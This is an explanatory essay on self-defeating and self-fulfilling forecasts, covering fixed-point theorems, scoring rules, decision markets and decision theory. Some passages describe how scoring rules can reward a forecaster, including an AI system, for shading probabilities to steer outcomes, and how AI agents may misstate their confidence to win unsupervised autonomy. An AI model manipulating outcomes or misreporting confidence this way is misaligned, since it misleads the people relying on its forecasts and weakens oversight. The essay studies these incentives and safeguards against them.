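The forecaster first publishes a risk of 60%, which would be correct if nobody responded to the forecast, but people do respond and the risk falls to 30%. If the forecaster corrects the forecast to 30%, fewer people are alarmed and the risk rises to 45%. Correcting it to 45% brings the risk down to 37.5%, and so on. According to *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), a short reply to Buck by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, this endless series of corrections first led people to think that correct public forecasts might be impossible in the social sciences.

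The forecaster can skip the series by looking for a number that equals the risk it brings about:

*p* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*

1.5*p* = 0.6

*p* = 0.4

If the forecaster publishes 40%, people believe it and change their behaviour because of it, and the resulting risk is 40%. A forecast that is still correct after people respond to it is called a *self-consistent forecast*, or in mathematical language a *fixed point* of the response function.

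Two papers published in 1954 proved that self-consistent forecasts exist under fairly general conditions. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, dealt with prices. Herbert Simon's paper dealt with elections, in which a published poll may draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog. The result assumes that the outcome is *bounded*, meaning that it stays between fixed limits, as a probability always does. It also assumes that the response function is *continuous*, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. If both assumptions hold, there is at least one self-consistent forecast.

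The proof for a single probability is short and uses the gap *R*(*p*) − *p*, where *R*(*p*) is the actual risk after someone publishes *p*.

1. When *p* is 0, the gap is *R*(0), which can't be negative because it is a probability.
2. When *p* is 1, the gap is *R*(1) − 1, which can't be positive.
3. If *R* is continuous, the gap changes without jumps as *p* goes from 0 to 1, so it must be zero somewhere.
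4. Where the gap is zero, *R*(*p*) = *p*.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain Simon's version with a pencil. Draw a square and its diagonal from bottom left to top right. Mark a point on the left edge for the outcome of forecasting 0 and a point on the right edge for the outcome of forecasting 1. You can't join the two points inside the square without touching the diagonal, unless you lift the pencil. On the diagonal, the forecast and the outcome are equal. (Grunberg and Modigliani used a more powerful theorem, due to the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.)

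In their reply to Buck, Grunberg and Modigliani complained that he had misread the theorem as describing a forecaster who gradually catches up with the public after a series of failures. In the example above, the corrections happen to converge on 40%. But suppose that publishing a forecast of *p* made the actual risk 1 − *p*. Publishing 60% would give 40%, and publishing 40% would give 60%, so the forecaster would alternate between the two forever. A self-consistent forecast of 50% would still exist, and a forecaster who could work out the response function could publish it on the first day.

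If a higher forecast never raises the risk, there can be only one self-consistent forecast, because a graph of risk against forecast that never rises can cross the diagonal, where the two are equal, only once. Self-fulfilling forecasts can have several. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper that publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Under the paper's assumptions about how the forecast affects the risk, the newspaper would be right if it published 10%, 60% or 90%, though the bank's customers would be unlikely to consider these forecasts equally good.

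The theorem also helps explain why the critics' conclusion seems so natural. Jonah predicted Nineveh's fall without giving a probability. Suppose the people would repent and be spared if he said the city would fall, but would carry on until it fell if he said it would be spared. Then neither prediction could come true. With probabilities, a forecaster has many more possible forecasts to choose from, and one of them may be right.

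### Why the true forecast may do less good

In the example, a published forecast of 40% is true because the risk is then 40%, while a forecast of 60% is false because the risk turns out to be 30%. If the harm would kill 2,000 people, an average of 200 more people would die after the true forecast than after the false one. Publishing 100% would be even less accurate, but it would bring the risk down to 10%.

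Exaggeration can work, but this argument for it assumes that people respond to every warning in the same way. Suppose that people find out about the exaggeration and become half as responsive, so that the actual risk is now 0.6 − 0.25*p*. Publishing 60% then leaves a risk of 45%, which is higher than the 40% that followed the honest forecast when people still trusted it. Returning to honest forecasts doesn't immediately bring the risk back to 40%, because the self-consistent forecast has risen to 48%. Whether the first exaggeration was worthwhile depends on how many warnings the forecaster will need to give and how quickly people notice. The forecaster can also publish the 60% without lying by labeling it as the risk if nobody responds.

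### When people respond all at once

Continuity is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose the council acts only on forecasts of at least 30%, and that its action cuts the risk from 60% to 10%.

- If the forecaster publishes less than 30%, the council does nothing and the risk is 60%.
- If the forecaster publishes 30% or more, the council acts and the risk is 10%.

Every probability the forecaster could publish is wrong, because publishing a number below 30% makes the actual probability 60%, and publishing 30% or more makes it 10%. In Simon's picture, the line jumps across the diagonal at 30% without touching it.

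A jump does not always rule out a self-consistent forecast. If the council acted only on forecasts of 70% or more, the forecaster could publish 60%, the council would do nothing, and 60% would be correct. If the council acted on any forecast of 5% or more, the forecaster could publish 10%, the council would act, and 10% would be correct. A self-consistent forecast is impossible only when the threshold is above the risk that remains after action and no higher than the risk without action. This is awkward because any council that would act on the original risk but accept the remaining risk has a threshold in that range.

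Harel collects several older objections to the continuity assumption. Karl Egil Aubert pointed out in 1982 that votes come in whole numbers. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can be 40% or 50% but never 42%, so a continuous response is impossible. In the same year, Øfsti and Østerberg added that people round what they read, so a forecast of 42.8752% has the same effect as one of 43%. Richard Henshel argued in 1995 that people react to thresholds. Shops charge $39.99 because they expect sales to drop at $40, and if they are right, demand changes abruptly at that price. Henshel also suggested that the theorem might be valid but not apply to any real case.

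That goes too far. In an electorate of a million, one vote is a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, so whole numbers and rounding may make the best forecast only very slightly wrong. A large jump in how people respond to a forecast is more serious, but it usually requires a single decision-maker or a threshold everyone shares. When thousands of households decide separately whether to leave a flood plain, some will leave at a forecast flood risk of 5% and others at 50%, so their combined response may be close to smooth.

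The forecaster's uncertainty about the threshold also smooths the response. Suppose the engineer thinks the council's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 20% and 40%. As the published forecast rises from 20% to 40%, the chance that the council acts rises steadily from 0 to 1. The engineer can then find a self-consistent forecast of about 31.4%. At that forecast, the council has a 57% chance of acting, and the resulting risk, averaged over the possible thresholds, is again 31.4%. An engineer who knows the exact threshold still has no correct number to publish, but the problem depends on knowing the threshold quite precisely.

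A correct forecast might also exist without anyone knowing enough to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, observes that to calculate the self-consistent forecast, the forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. If people believe it more or less, the correct forecast changes, as it did above when the public became half as responsive.

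Economists have not settled how often a correct forecast exists. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that at least one correct forecast exists in most cases of self-defeating forecasts. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved.

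### Inventive and hostile reactions

Harel sorts reactions to self-defeating forecasts by whether anyone could have predicted the reaction and whether the people reacting want to make the forecast false. Harel calls the wheat growers' reaction *weak* because it is predictable and they want only to protect their income. The theorem is meant for weak reactions, and it fails for them only when the response jumps across the diagonal, the line where the outcome equals the forecast.

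A *strong* reaction is one that nobody could have predicted, even though the people reacting are not trying to falsify the forecast. Harel imagines a physicist who calculates that an asteroid will hit Earth in 100 days and correctly judges that no existing technology can stop it. The news spurs an engineer to invent a technology that can, and the asteroid misses. Nobody could have included this invention in a response function beforehand, so Harel concludes that a correct public forecast is impossible in such cases. The example also counts against Morgenstern's belief that the problem affects only forecasts about society, because people made the physicist's forecast false even though it was about an asteroid.

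Harel's conclusion is right about the physicist's prediction of certainty but too strong for probabilities. The physicist could not have described the invention in advance, but could have recognized that frightened people might invent something, and published 95% instead of certainty. That figure would be partly a guess, but forecasters of ordinary events face the same difficulty because, as Harel accepts, people also invent things when no forecast has prompted them.

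In a *vicious* reaction, people aim to prove the forecaster wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show a coin before the other chooses, but they thought such reactions unimportant in practice. Harel is less sure, and imagines wheat growers whose price is set by a government economist. They deliberately grow less than the economist predicted, accept a poor year, and then point to the shortage as evidence that the price is too low. Harel suggests that some shortages under price controls may arise this way, but admits that there are other explanations and that companies would hide what they were doing.

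The engineer who stops the asteroid deliberately makes a forecast false, as a vicious reactor does. But the engineer wants to prevent a collision, and would have been delighted if the physicist had correctly forecast a miss. A vicious reactor, who wants the forecast to fail, would have responded to that forecast by arranging a collision. Like the engineer, people who heed warnings want to avoid the harm and would be content for the published probability to be accurate, so a self-consistent warning, one that stays accurate after people react to it, is at least possible.

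### Forecasts chosen partly by chance

Since 2020, computer scientists have studied these questions under the name *performative prediction*. Their examples are mostly systems that make predictions about many people. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to it and the traffic gets heavier. If a video site predicts that you will like a film and shows it prominently, you are more likely to watch it.

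Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two standards for such systems. A predictor is *performatively stable* if no alternative would have done better on the data that the predictor itself brought about. For a single published probability, this means being self-consistent. They compare stable predictors to echo chambers, because the resulting data never give a reason to change the predictor. A predictor is *performatively optimal* if it makes the smallest errors after accounting for its own effect on the outcome. It can do this by *learning* what people are like or by *steering* them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

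The council with a threshold of 30% has no stable single forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can still achieve a kind of calibration by choosing between forecasts at random. Suppose the forecaster faces many councils like this one and publishes 30% in about 60% of cases and 29.9% in the rest. The councils that read 30% act and face a 10% risk, and the councils that read 29.9% do nothing and face a 60% risk. The overall frequency of harm is

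0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 60% = 30%

which matches the average forecast almost exactly. To anyone who rounds to whole numbers, the forecaster always gives 30% and the harm happens 30% of the time.

Perdomo proves that a forecaster can do this for any response function, even one with jumps, without knowing the function beforehand. The forecaster publishes forecasts, observes the outcomes and corrects for past errors. In one version, the forecaster checks, for each possible forecast, whether earlier forecasts near it were too high or too low. If they were too low throughout the range, the forecaster publishes 100%, and if they were too high throughout, 0%. Otherwise the forecaster publishes a number at which the past errors balance out. Repeating this produces a collection of forecasting rules, and the final forecaster picks one of them at random each time. The method would work even against Harel's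 vicious reactors, because its calibration guarantee holds against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

This method has two limits for anyone issuing warnings. First, it needs many rounds of publishing and observing. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many rounds, and no one forecasting a catastrophe will get 100 rounds. Second, in a case like the council's, how well calibrated the forecasts are depends on the check we apply. Perdomo's guarantee covers checks that change gradually with the forecast. A check that separates 29.9% from 30% would show that the harm follows one of these forecasts 60% of the time and the other only 10%.

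Perdomo warns that the resulting forecasts may still be worthless. In his example, the probability of an event is one percentage point above the published forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is self-consistent. A random mixture of 50% and a number just above it passes the gradual checks, but it treats every event as a coin toss and explains none of the variation in what happens. Its average squared error is about the largest any forecast could have. A forecaster who published 0% every time would be wrong by one percentage point but would almost always predict the outcome correctly, because the event would happen only 1% of the time.

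The randomised forecast is worse than uninformative for the councils. It is calibrated only because the forecaster sometimes publishes 29.9%, which leaves a town unprotected. If the forecaster always published 30%, the forecast would overstate the risk every time, but the harm would occur a third as often.

### Why a good score can reward the wrong number

A *scoring rule* rewards a forecaster based on the probability they stated and what then happened. The quadratic score, one of the most common, subtracts a penalty equal to the square of the forecaster's error. If you forecast 30% and the event happens, the penalty is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. If it doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09. This rule is *proper*, meaning that you get the best expected score by publishing the probability you believe, as long as your forecast can't affect the event.

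Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this stops being true when the forecast changes the outcome. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there is a case with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which some other forecast scores better. And if the response function is smooth and drawn at random in a reasonable way, the best-scoring forecast, unless it is one of complete certainty, is almost never self-consistent.

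We can see why by splitting up the quadratic penalty. If the forecaster publishes *p* and the actual risk is *R*, the expected penalty is

*R*(1 − *R*) + (*p* − *R*)²

The term (*p* − *R*)² is the penalty for publishing a number that differs from the actual risk. The term *R*(1 − *R*) is the penalty from the event's uncertainty, and it is largest when the risk is 50%. A forecaster who cannot influence the risk can only reduce (*p* − *R*)², by being honest. But if publishing a slightly wrong number would move the risk away from 50%, doing so may lower the total penalty.

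In the continuous example, the actual risk is 0.6 − 0.5*p*. Putting this into the formula gives an expected penalty of

2*p*² − 1.7*p* + 0.6

which is smallest when *p* is 1.7 ÷ 4, or 42.5%. The actual risk is then 38.75%. The forecaster has overstated the danger by 3.75 percentage points and reduced the expected penalty from 0.24, for the honest 40%, to 0.23875. In the language of performative prediction, 40% is stable and 42.5% is optimal.

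The gain in score is tiny, and here the exaggeration happens to make people a little safer. If the danger is greater and people are less responsive, so that the actual risk is 0.9 − 0.3*p*, the self-consistent forecast is about 69%, but the best score comes from publishing about 66%, which raises the risk to about 70%. Because the risk is already above 50%, the forecaster can make the event more predictable by making the harm more likely. In the bank run, too, the score doesn't depend on which outcome people want. A correct forecast of 10% and a correct forecast of 90% earn the same expected quadratic score, although the bank will probably survive in one case and fail in the other.

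With the quadratic score and two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the error is at most the steepness of the response function multiplied by the published forecast's distance from 50%. The error in the example equals this limit, which is half of 7.5 points, or 3.75 points. In their simulations, which used straight-line response functions, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. These were toy models, so the figures are not estimates for real forecasters.

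Changing the scoring rule only partly helps. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that suitable rules can make the error as small as we like if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But the stakes then vary so much with the probability that the same small mistake might cost an expert millions of dollars near 67% and a few cents near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

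Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had reached a similar conclusion for two kinds of response and proposed paying forecasters differently. They would receive a flat fee, so they would gain nothing by moving the outcome, and would face a penalty if an audit found that they had misreported. Chan admits that it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm this way. The auditor would also need a definition of honesty. Chan counts a forecast as honest if it equals the probability before publication, which is 60% in the continuous example, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues would ask for 40%.

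Oesterheld and colleagues prefer to remove the forecaster's reason to influence the outcome. One of their methods trains an AI system to match the outcomes that followed its previous forecast, while treating those outcomes as fixed, so the system never gets credit for changing them. Under suitable conditions, its forecasts settle at a self-consistent number. A prediction market, where people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts, can come close to the same result if each trader can barely move the price. Such a trader has little to gain from trying to change the outcome through the price, and does better by betting on what will happen given the price everyone can see.

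## Conditional forecasts and the decisions they inform

The council that acts on any forecast of 30% or more left the engineer without a single correct number to publish. She can escape by publishing two: "The risk is 60% if you do nothing and 10% if you act." Unlike an overall forecast, the pair includes no guess about how the council will vote, so it stays correct whichever way the vote goes. (This assumes that the announcement affects the dam only through the council. If frightened residents also started digging their own channels, the engineer would have to allow for them under both options.)

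The council also needs both forecasts, with and without drainage, to decide whether to pay for the work. Suppose an old dam and a new dam each have an overall 20% risk of bursting. At the old dam, the risk is 60% without drainage and 10% with it, and the council is 80% likely to pay for drainage. At the new dam, the risk is 20% either way. If a burst would cost $100 million, drainage is worth up to $50 million at the old dam and nothing at the new one, but a councillor who sees only the overall forecasts can't tell the two dams apart. The councillor might even decide that 20% is tolerable and vote against draining the old dam, although the figure is that low only because the forecaster expected the vote to pass.

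### Seeing a response and making one

"The risk if people respond" can mean either the risk in cases where we see people respond or the risk if somebody makes the response happen. The two risks can differ greatly because people usually respond more often to worse dangers.

Take 200 towns threatened by floods, half of them in severe danger and half in mild danger. Towns in severe danger respond 80% of the time, and towns in mild danger respond 20% of the time. A response cuts the risk of harm from 90% to 40% where the danger is severe, and from 10% to 5% where it is mild, so it helps in both kinds of town. A statistician who came along afterwards would find this:

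| | Towns that responded | Towns that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Severe danger | 32 of 80 harmed | 18 of 20 harmed |
| Mild danger | 1 of 20 harmed | 8 of 80 harmed |
| All towns | 33 of 100 harmed | 26 of 100 harmed |

The observed risk is 33% with a response and 26% without one. Responding looks harmful because most of the towns that responded were in severe danger and most of the others were not. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

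Suppose a government decides for all 200 towns. If it stops every town from responding, the floods harm 90 of the severe towns and 10 of the mild ones, or 50% of the total. If it makes every town respond, the floods harm 40 severe towns and 5 mild ones, or 22.5%. The government needs to compare these two percentages, because if it used the observed figures instead, it would cancel a programme that more than halves the risk.

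The overall risk, given earlier as (1 − *q*) × *r* + *q* × *s*, must be calculated from the observed figures. Half of the towns respond, so the result is 0.5 × 26% + 0.5 × 33% = 29.5%, which matches the 59 harmed towns in the table. Using 50% and 22.5% instead would give 36.25%, which is too high because those figures don't account for towns responding where the danger is worst. In the dam examples, the same two numbers could be used for both prediction and decision because the council was no more likely to act when the dam was weaker.

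A forecast conditional on a policy can differ greatly from a forecast of the policy's effect. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking the AI model Claude Opus 5 about a US law that would pause the training of the most advanced AI systems. The model gave a 62% chance of an AI disaster costing over $1 billion if the law passed by the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing and predicted that Congress would pass it only after a major shock, which would probably bring the damage too, so the 62% did not mean that the law would cause a disaster. FutureSearch, which sells forecasts, considers the answer good but the question the wrong one for policymakers to ask.

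Researchers write the observed probability as P(harm | response) and the intervened one as P(harm | do(response)), in notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If we have records of how severe the danger was in each town, we can calculate the second from the observed risks in severe and mild towns, weighted by how common each kind of town is. If we don't, we can choose at random which towns respond, as medical trials do with patients. Dynomight gives an example of why doctors run such trials in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. Trials that assign vitamin D at random suggest that it may reduce the risk of death only a little.

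Forecasters who want to know the effect of their own forecasts have the same problem. If a lender predicts that a borrower will default and therefore charges more interest, the higher payments may cause the default. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, show that how much the prediction contributed can't, in general, be determined from the lender's records. The lender's software always gives the same prediction to applicants with the same details, so the records contain no identical applicants with different predictions to compare. Adding a little randomness to the predictions solves this. Sorting predictions into coarse categories can also help, because applicants just above and just below a boundary are nearly alike but receive different predictions.

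### Evidential and causal decision theory

Philosophers disagree about which of the two probabilities a rational person should use. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the option you would be happiest to learn you had chosen, so it uses the probability of each outcome given that you choose the option. *Causal decision theory* recommends the option with the best expected effects, so it uses the intervened probability.

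The example of the 200 towns seems to support causal theory. Under a crude application of evidential theory, a mayor who has read the table but doesn't know how dangerous the local river is should do nothing, because 26% is lower than 33%. But doing nothing can't make the river milder. It would only be evidence that the river is mild, and the mayor would be giving up the option that protects the town.

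Evidential theorists can plausibly reply that the towns that responded presumably did so because somebody noticed a warning sign, such as rising water. If this mayor has noticed the same signs, they are already part of the mayor's evidence, and the decision provides no further evidence about the river. If the mayor has noticed nothing, it is hard to see how the river could be influencing the decision. In both cases the table's bottom row is the wrong evidence for this mayor, and a careful evidential theorist will also recommend responding. Philosophers call this the "tickle defence", because in a similar puzzle about smoking the sign is an urge, or tickle, that the smoker can feel.

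Evidential and causal decision theory differ when a choice reveals something that the chooser has no other way of noticing. In Newcomb's problem, the standard example, a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to also take an open box containing $1,000. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. Evidential theory favors taking only the closed box, because people who do so get $900,000 on average, while people who take both get $101,000. Causal theory favors taking both, because the money is already in the closed box or not, and either way taking both gets you $1,000 more.

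A choice can also be evidence about something without any causal link between them. *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* describes a case in which either Jim or Kim knows the true chances of rain in New Orleans and of bad air in Shanghai. Jim thought rain much more likely than Kim did, so when you see rain in New Orleans, you trust Jim more and may come to expect bad air in Shanghai. A council's vote could be evidence in the same way. An outsider who hears that the council has paid for drainage may conclude that the more pessimistic of two engineers was right, and raise their estimate of the risk at other dams that both engineers inspected. The outsider's inference is sensible, but it gives the council no reason to vote against drainage.

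The dispute matters less for ordinary warnings than it first appears to, because a mayor who applies either theory carefully should compare 50% with 22.5%.

### Death in Damascus

Some predictors have already allowed for your reaction to the prediction. In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two philosophers who helped develop causal decision theory, discussed the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there. Death had been surprised in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

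Gibbard and Harper add that Death's appointment book is based on very good predictions made weeks earlier. The man will die if he is in the city named in the book and live otherwise. If the predictions are right 90% of the time, his chance of dying is 90% given that he stays in Damascus and 90% given that he goes to Aleppo, so the two cities are equally bad according to evidential theory.

Causal theory has more trouble, because whatever the man decides, he then has a reason to change his mind. The book already names one city, and he would be safe in the other. If he decides to go to Aleppo, he has good evidence that the book names Aleppo, so he would do better to stay in Damascus. If he decides to stay, the same reasoning favors leaving. His best hope might be to toss a coin whose result the predictor couldn't foresee, which would give him an even chance of being safe.

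In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow considers how to choose when you already know something about the results of your choice. He argues that such knowledge creates no new problem for causal decision theory, though he accepts that some old ones return in a different form.

Death's forecast resembles a self-consistent forecast in that it is still right after the man has heard it and reacted. A flood forecast can be self-consistent too, but residents can still escape the flood by leaving town, which might cut their risk of death from 20% to 1%. A forecaster who expects nearly everyone to leave may correctly announce that few people will die. A resident who concludes from this that it is safe to stay has mistaken an overall forecast for a forecast about those who stay.

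Gibbard and Harper's story is a better model of dangers that involve an opponent. Attackers who can predict which of two gates the guards will watch will use the other one. The guards may then get an accurate forecast that an attack will probably succeed whichever gate they choose. Guarding can still help if, like the man with the coin, they make their choice hard to predict.

### Who checks the forecast for the option not taken?

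If the council drains the dam, nobody will find out whether 60% was the right figure for leaving it alone. The outcome is evidence only about the forecast for the option the council chose. This makes the engineer harder to judge, and it can give experts a reason to lie.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed collecting conditional forecasts through *decision markets*. His *Conditional Markets* uses the example of a government that wants to know whether moving troops would lead to war. Traders bet on war in two separate markets. One refunds all bets unless the troops move, and the other refunds all bets unless the troops stay. The government then compares the two markets' prices, which serve as forecasts of the chance of war with and without the move. Hanson later called government by such markets *futarchy*. Voters would decide what outcomes they wanted, and the government would use the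 markets to pick the policies most likely to produce them.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, shows how this can go wrong. In its example, a manager will hire whichever of two developers seems more likely to finish a project on time. The markets give developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert who earns money by improving the forecasts thinks the right figures are 70% for A and 80% for B.

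If the expert honestly raises A's forecast to 70%, the manager hires B, so nobody learns how A would have done and the expert earns nothing. But if the expert also lowers B's forecast to 69%, the manager hires A and the expert is paid for improving A's forecast. With the quadratic score, the expected reward is (0.7 − 0.6)², or 0.01. The expert isn't penalized for lying about B because B is never hired and the forecast is never tested. The manager ends up with a developer who has a 70% chance of finishing on time instead of one with an 80% chance.

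Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who first analysed this problem formally, showed that if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule gives every trader in a decision market a reason to be honest.

Chen and colleagues found a remedy with two parts. The manager must leave every option some chance of being chosen, and must divide each expert's score by the chance that the chosen option had. Suppose the manager hires the favourite 95% of the time and the other developer 5% of the time. An honest expert's improvement to A's forecast now counts only 5% of the time, but the manager multiplies the score by 20 when it does, so the expected reward is 0.01:

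0.05 × (0.01 ÷ 0.05) = 0.01

The lie about B no longer helps. Making A the favourite raises to 95% the chance that A's score counts, but it reduces the multiplier to match, so the expected reward for A stays at 0.01. Because the manager will sometimes hire B, the false forecast of 69% carries an expected penalty of (0.8 − 0.69)², or 0.0121, which leaves the liar 0.0021 worse off on average.

They also prove that every remedy needs the random choices. If an option has no chance of being chosen, an expert's belief about it can't affect the expert's expected score, so no payment can ensure that an honest report earns more in expectation than a dishonest one.

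The drawback is that the manager must occasionally hire somebody who looks worse. Doing this less often creates another problem. If the manager hires the less promising developer only once in 1,000 times, the score on that occasion has to be multiplied by 1,000. As *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out, rewards then vary wildly and the decision-maker risks a very large loss. A water company could perhaps leave one in 20 minor repairs to chance, but no government will decide at random whether to evacuate a city.

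Chen and colleagues also assume that the expert doesn't care which option is chosen. People who issue warnings usually care a great deal, and an engineer who badly wants the dam drained may accept a bad score to get it. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) finds a similar conflict for AI agents that are allowed to act without supervision only if they report enough confidence. Such an agent may have a reason to misstate its confidence even if somebody scores every report, because the report also determines whether it gets to do the task.

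### Do decision markets measure causes?

Even if every trader is honest, the prices may not measure the effect of a decision. A market on epidemic deaths in cities that lock down would show a high number, because cities lock down when the epidemic is bad. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this criticism of futarchy in 2015, and the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight revived it in *Prediction market does not imply causation* in 2022 and more aggressively in June 2025.

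Dynomight's 2025 essay describes a market for each of two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B is rigged to land the same way every time, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads. When the markets close, somebody flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract on it if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but Dynomight predicted that traders would pay more for B. If other people discover that B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay out, but if they discover that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and anyone who bet on it will get a refund. This makes a contract on B worth far more than 59 cents.

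Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, then ran this market, with an announcement of B's true nature 24 hours before the close. Coin B soon traded at about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agreed that these prices were badly biased, but said he had known about the problem since 1999. It arises only when traders set the price before new information appears and somebody then uses that information to decide. The last prices before the close, after everyone knew what coin B was, did reflect the real chances. Hanson therefore recommended using prices from just before the decision and letting anyone who knows the decision-makers' private information trade. If nobody knows when the information will arrive, he would hold a fresh market before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options.

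The Manifold article largely takes Hanson's side. It compares the coins to gerrymandering, a real defect of elections but one people can guard against. It also reports a contest in which traders used decision markets to play rock-paper-scissors against a single opponent and won 4–3. That result is hardly evidence, since players choosing at random would win such a match about half the time.

Hanson's conditions are hard to meet for decisions that follow warnings, because ministers have secret briefings and a government that orders an evacuation reveals something about what was in them. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a market would otherwise have approved, as a further safeguard. A reader commented that this would help only if the bets counted just the random rejections, as the example of the 200 towns shows. Suppose the authorities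 stop five of the 100 responding towns at random. Adding those five to the towns that did nothing raises the observed risk without a response only from 26% to about 28%, so responding still looks like a mistake. But the risk averages 74% in the five stopped towns and 33% in the towns that went ahead. Comparing only these two groups shows that responding more than halved the risk for the towns that chose it.

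Alexander proposed a different fix in January 2026, in *Mantic Monday*. In his example, voters want to know which party would be better for the economy. There is a 25% chance that somebody will strike oil before the election, which would help both the economy and the Republicans' chances of winning. With or without oil, the Democrats' policies would add three percentage points more to growth than the Republicans' would. Ordinary conditional markets would show an advantage of only about 1.4 points, because a Republican victory is evidence of oil. Alexander would add a second set of markets, in which people bet on what the first set's prices will be on the day before the election. Everyone will know by then whether there is oil, so those prices will be unbiased either way, and today's forecast of them will show the full three-point advantage. As he admits, this fails if voters know something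 on election day that the market doesn't.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* rejects all these repairs. Its main example is a plan to spend half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square, which would slightly harm the economy. If traders believe that a market approves such extravagance only in good times, they will treat approval as a sign of good times and pay more for contracts that pay according to national welfare *if the bull is approved*. The higher price then gets the bull approved. A sensible rescue package could be rejected because approving it would suggest that a crisis was coming. These errors can occur without a minister who has secret information, so letting the market decide doesn't prevent them.

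This could happen, but only if some traders haven't yet learned what the others know about the economy. If prices already reflect all of that knowledge, nobody learns anything new from approving the bull, and traders who overpaid for bets conditional on approval will lose money. But they would be comparing the price of those bets with the price of bets conditional on rejection. If the market is sure to approve the bull, all the rejection bets will be refunded, so nobody can profit by correcting their price. This is Othman and Sandholm's problem again, and it suggests that the traders' superstition could survive even when each of them knows it is false.

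The essay also criticizes markets whose bets count only when a coin decides the policy. Prices in these markets should reflect the policy's causal effect. But if the coin decides only 1% of the time and officials follow the prices in most other cases, a company that wants a government contract can bid up its own price at little risk, because its bets would rarely count. By the essay's arithmetic, the company could afford to stake about 160 times the value of the contract. When the coin does decide, it picks each option half the time, so a better-informed trader who bet against the company would have only a 0.5% chance of being paid, and therefore little reason to bet. The inverse weighting that Chen and colleagues use would restore the incentive by multiplying the payments by 200, if somebody were willing to fund them.

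There is little evidence from real organisations. In the 2000s Ford ran conditional markets on whether customers would like new car features if the company tested them. Features with low market prices did even worse than those prices implied. A possible explanation, suggested in the essay, is that traders took a decision to test a feature as a sign that it was good. That may be right, but Ford also seems to have refunded bets on features it never showed to customers, which makes the results harder to interpret.

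Hanson and his critics agree on more than their titles suggest. Both accept that conditional market prices can be biased when a decision reveals hidden information. Dynomight wants more of these markets and would treat their prices like any other observational statistics. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson wrote that there was "simply no need" to assess a causal relation, because under decision theory we should pick the option with the highest expected utility. That is true only after we have decided which probabilities to use in calculating expected utility. In his later advice on avoiding bias, he assumes that decision-makers want the causal ones.

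FutureSearch's solution is to tell its AI forecaster to imagine being in the room with a decision-maker who is about to choose, and to forecast what would follow from each option. The company says this works when one identifiable person is deciding soon, supplies the relevant background and can't easily reverse the decision. A charity considering a grant may meet all four conditions, but Congress meets almost none, and the company admits that it has not solved the problem in its own example, the pause on AI training. Its evidence that the method works is mostly that the forecaster's reasoning looks right, which is some support but doesn't measure how accurate the forecasts are.

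### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Chen and colleagues leave the decision partly to chance. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed leaving it to chance whether anyone reads the forecast. He and Xavier O'Rorke described the idea in 2017 for an *oracle*, meaning an AI system that only answers questions. It works as follows:

1. The system produces a forecast, which nobody sees yet.
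2. A random device decides whether to release it. Say there is a 1% chance that it stays hidden.
3. If the forecast stays hidden, a scoring rule compares it with what eventually happens.
4. If people do read the forecast, the system receives a fixed score whatever happens.

A system that optimizes only its score cannot raise it by influencing readers, because the score never depends on what happens after someone has read the forecast. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

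In the earlier example, Oesterheld and colleagues would ask for the self-consistent forecast of 40%, while Armstrong's system would give 60%, the risk if nobody responds. People who read the 60% forecast will reduce the risk to 30%, so it would be a poor forecast of what will actually happen. But it is an honest forecast of the baseline risk, and producing it doesn't require knowing how people's responses to a forecast would change the risk.

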